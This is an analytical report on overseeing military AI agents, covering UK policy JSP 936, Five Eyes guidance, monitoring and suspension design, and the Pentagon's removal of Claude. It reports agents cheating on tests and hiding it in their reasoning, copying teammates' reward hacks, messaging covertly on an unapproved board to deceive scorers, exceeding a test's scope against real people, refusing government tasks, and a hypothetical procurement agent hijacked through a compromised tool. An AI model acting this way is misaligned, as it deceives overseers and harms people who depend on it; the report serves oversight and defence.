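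After an update to an AI system, testers must check its existing behaviour as well as the new behaviour. Staff must also monitor the system's performance and the conditions in which it operates, at a rate that suits the context. They must do this even if nobody has declared a change, so the monitoring could reveal that an agent has gradually drifted. But the policy sets no intervals, and a busy project team could decide that once a year was appropriate.

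If a system causes severe harm or behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must halt it safely and keep it out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. The policy doesn't specify who gives the order to halt. It covers suspension in much more detail than retirement. Plans should cover obsolete software and data, and training has to include situations where staff must go back to older ways of working, which would help a supply office that had lost its agent. The policy has no instructions for removing an agent's access, deleting what it has stored or finding the other systems that rely on it.

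### A policy that barely mentions agents

JSP 936 covers most military AI agents, though it uses the words "AI agents" only once, in a paragraph on dividing work between people and machines. Its examples include tools for logistics planning and for developing courses of action. It describes an autonomous system as one that takes a high-level goal from a person and chooses how to achieve it, a description that fits an agent well.

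The policy's division of AI into robotic and digital systems fits the pump agent less well. Robotic systems are physical and usually move, while digital systems mainly produce information. The pump agent is digital, but it also operates pumps. The policy acknowledges that the line is blurred, so the mismatch is mostly a matter of wording.

The exemption for office software is a more serious problem. JSP 936 excludes common tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where "the risk associated with the resulting material is low", and leaves users responsible for checking the output. That is sensible for a tool that drafts memos, but office software can now include agents that send messages or delete files. Because the exemption depends on what a tool writes rather than what it does, it could cover an agent that writes a harmless summary while deleting the only copy of the original. The ministry offers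 its examples only as a guide, so an official could still decide that the policy applies to such an agent.

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. No revised version seems to be public. After March 2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells still described the policy as the main framework in *AI in defence*. The ministry was updating its wider approach to responsible AI by December 2025, when officials asked its ethics panel for advice. Panel members wanted the new document to cover agentic AI, cyber security risks and the ethical risks of not using AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The pressure to adopt AI has grown since then. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions.

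### Testing agents that defend a network

The same panel had discussed agents at length in February 2025. Nick Colosimo of the defence company BAE Systems warned that unbounded agency would create unbounded risk, and listed ways to set limits, such as independent safeguards and checks while the system runs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for that meeting record that engineers can adapt existing methods to swarms of physical machines, but that this might be harder for cyber applications.

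Two months later, the British defence company QinetiQ described a test of cyber agents for Dstl, the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. QinetiQ had developed a blueprint for testing agents that defend military networks without waiting for a person. The process has six phases and repeats cycles of evaluation and refinement to reduce uncertainty about the main risks. QinetiQ tried it on agents that three other companies had developed and trained: Applied Data Science Partners, BMT and Frazer-Nash Consultancy. This division of work is a strength, because companies that train an agent have an interest in seeing it pass.

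The agents had to protect a simulated military communications network and restore it after an attack. The simulation included two types of attacking software, a range of network users and four mission objectives. QinetiQ scored the agents on how well the users could still achieve those objectives. An agent that stopped an intruder by disconnecting half the headquarters would score badly on this measure, but might score well if the evaluators counted only blocked attacks.

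QinetiQ compared the network's performance with and without attacks, and with and without a defending agent. These invented figures illustrate why all four combinations matter.

| | No agent | With agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% mission success | 90% |
| Attack | 50% | 80% |

The agent recovers 30 of the 45 percentage points of mission success lost to an attack. On days without an attack, it lowers mission success by five points, perhaps by blocking legitimate users, and a test consisting only of attacks would not show this loss. If *q* is the share of days with an attack, the agent improves average mission success only when 30*q* > 5(1 − *q*), or when attacks occur on more than one day in seven.

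QinetiQ's account includes no scores, so outsiders can't fill in a table of the actual results. QinetiQ reports that the measures showed each agent's strengths and weaknesses, and that more varied training could make future agents more robust. The evaluators retested the best agent in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment, and found that the two environments were configured differently.

The agents had trained in PrimAITE, the same simulator that QinetiQ used for the first evaluation, so an agent could do well there partly by learning the simulator's quirks. Only the winner went on to PalisAIDE, so the test can't show whether the runner-up would have coped better with realistic conditions. The attackers were also two known types of software, so the results are weak evidence about a human intruder who searches for the agent's weaknesses.

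The evaluators developed tools to interpret the agents' behaviour, but QinetiQ doesn't say whether the three companies shared their training data or the agents' internal workings with them. Evaluators who see only behaviour are unlikely to find a flaw that somebody planted during training, unless the test happens to trigger it.

QinetiQ's statement that the demonstration succeeded deserves some caution, because the company is describing its own work on a web page that invites readers to collaborate. An account from Dstl, the customer, that included scores would be stronger evidence. QinetiQ acknowledges that before anyone deploys such agents, there need to be frameworks for deciding when an agent is good enough to accept, and more work on how agents and human operators cooperate. The blueprint can produce evidence, but the ministry still needs a standard for judging it.

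### The "sticking plaster"

A network defender often can't wait for a person, because an intruder may reach the next computer before anyone has read the first alert. Stuart Nelson of the company Plexal applied this concern more broadly in *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article for the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). "Sticking plaster" is a British term for an adhesive bandage and, figuratively, a temporary fix.

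Nelson accepts that human oversight is necessary, because somebody has to be responsible when AI makes a wrong decision. He thinks it works well for slow, low-risk tasks. But agents may act faster than people can respond, and people can't see some attacks. If an enemy has falsified a sensor feed, for example, the operator sees the same false data as the agent. The operator may ask for an explanation, but AI often writes that too, and the explanation can hide the flaw. Nelson therefore wants systems that withstand manipulation without human help, are tested continuously under realistic conditions, and involve a person only when it really matters.

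Nelson's reasoning is convincing for attacks that corrupt everything the operator sees, though he cites no experiment or incident in which a human check failed. It is less convincing when the operator can check another source, for instance by telephoning a depot. JSP 936 recommends identifying such sources whenever AI advises an operator. Nelson's remedy also seems to let the agent decide when to consult a person. Davidovic's argument is strongest against that design, and an attacker who has misled the agent may also have kept it from asking.

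JSP 936 is closer to Nelson's view than his title suggests. Its security section says that a system may need to defend and monitor itself "with minimal manual interference". It requires human responsibility, which doesn't mean that a person must approve every action. The officer responsible for a network-defence agent could decide in advance which computers it may disconnect, require a test against new attacks and withdraw the agent if it fails, without approving individual disconnections.

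The UK Ministry of Defence gives several reasons for keeping people responsible. It regards humans as unique moral agents, so responsibility for lawful and ethical use can't pass to software. Ministers also have to assure Parliament that military AI is safe, and they need evidence from officials who have reviewed the risks. Finally, the ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual output of a machine-learning system. It relies on testing to establish the overall risk, and somebody then has to judge whether that risk is worth taking.

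None of this makes a system harder to attack. Naming an officer improves security only if that officer has the time, evidence and authority to refuse a bad system. Otherwise, it mainly provides someone to blame. Relying on human checks is most dangerous when a project counts them as working safeguards without testing them, which the ministry's method of rating residual risk allows.

In December 2025, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the ethics panel that a wrong output from AI that advises on targets causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. He concluded that safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. That works for advice, but when an agent disconnects a computer by itself, the user has no chance to disregard the output. The safeguards then have to be limits set beforehand on what the agent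 can do, or a quick way to reconnect the computer afterwards.

### The rules in practice

In its October 2025 report, the ministry describes its progress on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Over half of its organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, and most had a strong understanding of where they used AI. The biggest difficulty was a shortage of qualified people. The report draws on statements by the officers responsible for carrying out the policy, so it is probably generous. It gives no number of AI systems, no breakdown by risk rating and no example of a system being halted, and it doesn't discuss agents. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and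 AI.

A freedom of information request revealed in November 2026 that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

This doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. JSP 936 requires documents to state clearly if AI helped to produce them, but it doesn't require a central count. The policy follows its own rule, noting that AI helped with its cover page and foreword. Low-risk office tools fall outside the policy, which explicitly makes their users responsible for checking. It is unclear whether a policy document always counts as low-risk, and the exemption leaves that judgement largely to the person using the tool. A wrong figure in a paper on ammunition stocks could affect what the forces buy for years. Without central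 records, the ministry would find it hard to tell how often staff label their documents.

The disclosure is weak evidence about whether the ministry keeps track of agents, because it concerns documents. A ministry that doesn't count AI-assisted documents might still keep careful records of every agent with access to a supply system or a network. Individual defence organisations track their own AI, according to the ministry's 2025 report, and their records may include agents. The disclosure applies most directly to agents that draft documents for a person to edit, like those on GenAI.mil, since their work would presumably also go uncounted.

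It does suggest that one request from the ethics panel will be hard to meet. In December 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence recorded a suggestion that future doctrine should look at how to track the many small actions that different AI systems inform, and how people checked them. For the pump agent, that would mean connecting a stock query on Tuesday with an empty shelf at another base on Friday. Labels on finished documents are much simpler to record, and the ministry doesn't yet collect even those centrally.

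## Permissions and monitoring in use: the Five Eyes guidance

An investigator trying to connect a stock query on Tuesday with an empty shelf on Friday needs to know which agent made the query, what powers it had and who could have stopped it. On 1 May 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published joint advice on these matters (CISA, 2026). The two American signatories are CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon.

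The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is general, non-binding advice. Its central position is that agents are IT systems, so organisations should secure them with methods they already know, such as least privilege and continuous monitoring. But the agencies also want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They even suggest that, before giving an agent a repetitive task, organisations ask whether the task could be dropped. Hegseth's January strategy has nearly the opposite priority, treating slowness as the greater risk.

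### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups. The military examples here are invented.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A scheduling agent can read every calendar at a headquarters, so an intruder who controls it learns the date of an operation |
| Design and configuration | The builders set the system up insecurely | An agent gets access to an ally's ship positions for an exercise, checks its permissions only at start-up, and keeps reading the positions after the exercise ends |
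| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone tricks it | An agent with the goal of keeping as many trucks as possible available cancels their safety inspections |
| Structure | A fault spreads through the connections between agents and tools | A fuel agent invents a figure when its data feed fails, and three planning agents build on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | A convoy goes to the wrong town after four agents have each handled part of the order, and each log shows only one part |

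The groups of risks overlap, and a measure against one group sometimes reduces a risk in another. To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the insider doesn't belong to the IT group. A better-behaved model might have refused, but denying the agent permission to delete logs would have prevented the deletion however the model behaved.

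Structural risk is particularly relevant to platforms that host many suppliers. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents favour tools with persuasive ones. On a system like NGC2, a company could win traffic from a rival by calling its route planner "the most accurate and up to date". An attacker could promote a malicious tool in the same way, or give it a name very close to that of a trusted tool. The agencies recommend a standard, neutral format for descriptions and a list of approved tools and versions. A platform owner could adopt both cheaply, and the neutral format would also make competition between suppliers fairer.

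### The procurement agent

The fullest example in the guidance is a hypothetical agent that handles purchasing. Its failure develops in six steps.

1. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers on its own.
2. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files. Nobody reviews these permissions after the first day.
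3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it.
4. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that the organisation had considered low-risk.
5. Through that tool, the attacker sends carefully worded requests and gains the use of the agent's powers. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do, and no alarm sounds.
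6. The logs record every action under the name of a trusted agent, so they look normal and the organisation discovers the fraud late.

This is the confused deputy problem again. Six of the measures that the agencies recommend would have affected the outcome in different ways.

| Measure | What it would have changed | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | The organisation could have told requests from the tool, the agent and other agents apart, and cut off one of them | A deceived agent still acts under its own valid identity |
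| Least privilege | The agent could have prepared payments without being able to approve them | Whatever harm the remaining powers allow |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen key would have expired within minutes | An attacker who works through the running agent can have it request new keys |
| Approval for irreversible acts | A person would have seen each payment before it left | The request looks genuine, so a busy reviewer may approve it |
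| Protected logs | The attacker could not have erased the evidence | The attacker didn't need to erase anything, because the entries looked normal |
| Rollback | Staff could have restored the contracts and the agent's earlier settings | The money has gone |

Least privilege would have helped most, because it works even if nobody notices the attack. But it has to limit totals as well as single actions. If the pump agent may place any order under $4,000, an attacker who makes it place one a minute can spend almost $5.8 million in a day. At a base that normally places five such orders a day, a daily limit of $20,000 would rarely block a legitimate order.

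Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a different attack, the theft of the secret key an agent uses to prove its identity. A stolen key that lasts 90 days remains valid for another 45 days on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for one that lasts 15 minutes. The agencies recommend issuing keys for powerful actions only when the agent needs them.

Protected logs would have helped little in this case. The agencies advise keeping agents in an environment from which they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Both measures are sensible, but an accurate entry reading "procurement agent approved payment" would not have revealed the fraud. A useful entry would also record which tool's message led to the approval, so that investigators could search for every payment that followed a message from the compromised tool.

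A separate identity makes such entries possible. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and a place in a trusted registry, which the owner regularly compares with the agents that are running. The system should refuse access to any agent missing from the registry. The Marine Corps' planned registry could serve this purpose, but an agent that uses its owner's login would still go undetected, because the log would show only the owner. For the roughly half a million agents on GenAI.mil, a registry would have to be automatic.

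### What a monitor can see

A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent at work. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says a monitor should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. There are four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | For the pump agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | It queries the inventory, then orders twelve pumps from the northern depot | What a tool does afterwards, if the tool runs outside the monitored system |
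| Data read | It opens the tracking notice and two stock records | Whether the agent used what it read |
| Stated reasoning | It writes that the northern depot has the right part | Reasons that the model didn't write down |
| Results | Twelve pumps reach the workshop on Friday | Harm elsewhere, such as another base's empty shelf |

Comparing these kinds of evidence reveals more than any one of them does. If an agent reports that it checked the stock but the inventory database has no record of a query, the monitor can establish that the report is false without any analysis of the model. The agencies recommend that several independent monitors check agents' reports against the system's logs.

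An agent's stated reasoning is the least reliable evidence of what it did. In tests published in July 2026, the AI Security Institute examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in their written reasoning, CyberScoop reported. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit the cheating when asked. All five are older than the current models, but asking the pump agent whether it followed the rules would still be a poor substitute for reading its tool calls.

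In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

Logs are still worth keeping. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. METR compiled the collection before several more serious incidents in the summer of 2026, so it may give too optimistic a picture of current agents.

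The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find the important entries. Software can screen them first. NIST used an automated tool to look for cheating in the transcripts of earlier tests, and people then confirmed each successful case it found. NIST warned that the tool might have missed some cases. An audit like this takes much less staff time than having people read everything, but it takes place after the agent has acted.

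### Alarms and the power to suspend

To stop an agent in time, a monitor has to raise an alarm while the agent is working. The agencies suggest alarms for unusual patterns of behaviour, changes in an agent's identity or permissions, goals that have drifted from the approved ones, and differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions.

Treating all of these alike would overwhelm the staff. Suppose a depot's pump agent handles 200 late shipments a day with 15 tool calls each, or 3,000 calls, and one call every ten days is harmful. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls but flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 30 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 330 is real. Checking the alarms at ten minutes each takes five hours a day, and the duty officer will probably stop reading them carefully after a week of false alarms.

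It would be better to stop the agent at once for a few clearly defined violations and collect the merely unusual cases for a daily review. The pump agent should stop immediately if it calls a tool outside its approved list, tries to change its own permissions, asks to delete a log or exceeds its spending limit. It has no legitimate reason to do any of these things, so false alarms should be rare. An order from a depot it has never used can wait for the review, unless the order is large.

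The agencies recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, ways for people to interrupt a task, and a clear assignment of responsibility for errors. They don't name an official who may suspend an agent, and neither does JSP 936, the British policy.

For the pump agent, a reasonable arrangement would let the monitoring software pause it, any duty officer keep it suspended, and only its named owner restart it. If the software pauses the agent at two in the morning because it tried to open ammunition records, the duty officer can keep it suspended without knowing why it did so, and the owner can find the cause later. Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary pause means a few phone calls for the sergeant, while restarting a compromised agent could do far more harm.

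That reasoning is weaker in combat. If a false alarm causes software to suspend an agent that warns of missile launchers, soldiers may lose a warning they need. The commander should decide beforehand which powers to remove at each level of alarm. For example, a first alarm could stop the agent from sending messages to other systems but leave its search function running, with a label warning staff not to rely on it.

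Suspension also has to cover anything the agent has started. Some agents create others to do part of their work, and these may keep running after the first agent stops. The agencies want every transfer of authority between agents to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. With that record, the duty officer could suspend the pump agent and the agents it created together. Someone would still have to phone to cancel any orders the agent had already sent.

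The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access went beyond their task during one test and took sustained action against real people. It reported the incident in August 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described the institute's plan for monitoring that would detect and block a malicious agent as it worked. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had added this monitoring, tightened internet access and redesigned its tests, and could resume most of them. The institute owned the tests and could stop them without harming anyone who depended on them. A pause of several weeks would be much harder for a headquarters that had come to rely on its agents.

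### How current agents behave

The amount of monitoring an agent needs depends partly on its model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

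Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A pump agent that empties another base's shelves would make much the same mistake.

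GenAI.mil offers models from all three companies, but the versions on military platforms may differ from the ones Gray Swan tested, and so may their instructions and tools. The margins of error are also wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 50.9%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

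Most real tasks probably offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. If one late shipment in 20 gives the pump agent such a chance, a depot with 200 late shipments a day would produce ten chances daily. At Gray Swan's rates, an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every twelve days, one built on Gemini 4 Neon about four times every five days, and one built on Grok 4.7 about five times a day. A weekly audit might be enough for the Astra agent, but the Grok agent would need a check on every order.

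A model that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to attack. Faisal notes that the ranking changes on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, which measures whether hostile text in the material an agent reads can be used to take control of it. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. The attack on the procurement agent resembles this test more than the cheating test, so a buyer who looked only at cheating rates could choose the wrong model for a purchasing job.

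Tests of single agents also leave out what agents learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated afterwards. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

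These tasks had automated checks that an agent could fool, and many military tasks have no such check. But the result weakens the agencies' suggestion that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person also approving those with high stakes. If five agents have all read the same record of an accepted shortcut, their joint approval may be little more reliable than one agent's. Vaid also found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So as well as suspending the agent that started the cheating, the owner has to remove the cheat from the shared record and check the agents that read it.

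Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody monitors. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the scoring software. Monitoring only the approved channels would have missed these messages.

### Low-risk tasks and targets

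The guidance gives two versions of its advice on where to use agents. Its introduction recommends that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but its conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones could follow. The agencies probably meant low-risk tasks as a starting point, because the approvals they recommend for high-stakes actions make sense only if agents sometimes take part in them.

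Less than eight weeks after the NSA signed this advice, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents prepare options about what to strike. The Pentagon's AI office leads that project, not the NSA, and advice from one part of a large department often has little effect on another. Still, the guidance seems to apply to defence at least in part, because the NSA's release, reproduced in Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*, describes it as covering critical infrastructure "including the defence sector".

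GenAI.mil offered agents for office tasks three months before the Pentagon announced Agent Network, so the Pentagon could argue that it began with low-risk work. But most of those agents could not act through other software, so running them gave little practice in controlling agents that can. Agents that continuously scan intelligence are also doing sensitive work, even if preparing options were low-risk, as the Pentagon could argue, because a commander makes the decision.

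The best reason to start with tasks like ordering pumps is that mistakes are found quickly and do little harm. If the agent orders the wrong pump, a mechanic notices and sends it back. If a targeting agent leaves out a report that a building is a school, the staff may learn of it only after the strike, or never. An enemy also has far more reason to plant hostile text in intelligence reports than in a parts catalogue. Starting with simple tasks also gives the platform's owner time to get identities, logs and alarms working, which the Army had not done when its early NGC2 prototype gave every authorized user access to everything. The agencies add that gaps in current methods of testing agents' security can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

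The best case for using agents in targeting now starts with the danger of waiting. The agencies give no date by which testing methods will be mature, and an enemy may not wait for them. If an agent finds a missile launcher an hour before an analyst would have, it may save the people the missile would have killed. An agent that can only read reports and write options also has less power than the procurement agent, which pays suppliers, so it may better satisfy the principle of least privilege. And a force could spend two years using agents to order pumps and learn almost nothing about how well they recognise launchers, because test results hold only for the role and conditions in which testers obtained them.

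This last argument is right about the agents' judgement but not about the controls around them. A duty officer who has practised suspending a pump agent can suspend a targeting agent in much the same way, and a registry that works for one will work for the other. The Pentagon could also gather evidence about how well agents perform at targeting without letting them influence any strikes. It could run them beside the staff during exercises, or on data from past operations, and compare their options with what the staff chose and what later turned out to be true.

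Such trials would delay the benefits by some months, which would matter a great deal if a war began in the meantime. A commander could shorten the delay by first using the agents only to find reports analysts had missed, while people kept writing and ranking the options.

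## Retiring a supplier's model: the removal of Claude

Permanently replacing an agent's model, as the Pentagon had to do in 2026, is harder than suspending the agent for a few weeks. In March, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, Anthropic's model, from all its systems within 180 days, while American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. The work took about seven months. The removal followed a dispute with Anthropic over what the contract allowed, not a failed test.

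### Two limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what staff asked the model to do.

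In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a new term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. In January 2026, Hegseth's strategy memorandum made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Pentagon officials argued that the President and the law should determine how the military fights, and that a supplier with a list of forbidden uses would hold a veto. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that there was a lot of grey area around the two categories, and that it would be unworkable to negotiate each use with the company or to have Claude unexpectedly block one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later told the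 court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception, though a commander under attack could hardly wait for such a call.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. He said that both limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing military operations. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

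The argument about weapons is partly factual, and testing could help settle it. A limit that lapsed once Claude passed an agreed test might have satisfied both sides. How far the government should use AI to watch its own citizens is mostly a political question. A software company has less claim to special knowledge on that question, though it is free to refuse the work. Because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, the contract gave the company less of a veto than officials feared, and it protected the public less than it might seem to.

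### The designation and the order to remove

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage a system. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

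The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, or until 1 September, to remove the company's products from its systems and networks. The ban also applied to defence contracts.

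Michael made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also wrote that the company had become hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in active operations. Anthropic answered that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei had already told officials that he had no objection to the operation in question. The government's lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

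It seems odd to call a supplier a danger and then keep using its product in a war for six months, a point Anthropic made in court, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The lawyers' later argument partly answers this. An installed copy of Claude doesn't change, so if the danger lies in the next version, the Pentagon can keep running the one it has tested. But in that case the deadline was not urgent, because the Pentagon could have refused new versions and taken as long as it needed to replace the old one.

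### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California over one law and in Washington over the other. In March, Lin (2026), the federal judge in California, suspended the measures before her but wrote that the Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, contractors therefore still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

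On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about covert sabotage to an open contract dispute. The government's own conduct weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials also kept discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

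In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) (No. 26-1049), by contrast, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

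The two rulings can both stand because they concern different measures.

| Measure | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Upheld in Washington |
| Parallel designation for national security systems | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Struck down in California |
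| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government's lawyers conceded | Struck down in California |
| Ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government | The President's directive | Blocked in California |

Suppose a company makes trucks for the Army and also writes software for hospitals. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of the trucks' software, but it can't stop the company from using Claude in its hospital software.

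The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the Pentagon acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the majority in Washington concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The courts also had different concerns. Lin gave weight to the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers run on every new Claude model before approving it for operations. These tests offer less protection than they seem to, because ordinary tests can easily miss a planted trigger. But that is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box".

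The majority's concern about refusals is more practical, since a model can refuse a task without anyone tampering with it. One known case involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. A military user could reduce this risk by testing its planned tasks on the exact version it will use.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The case was still open in November. Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch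 from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would prohibit designating an American company for declining contract terms. Neither a court win for Anthropic nor a new law would by itself bring Claude back, because the Pentagon can choose another supplier without designating any company a risk.

### Seven months of removal

On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Engineers first had to install other models in government-controlled computing environments, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified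 systems as replacements (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

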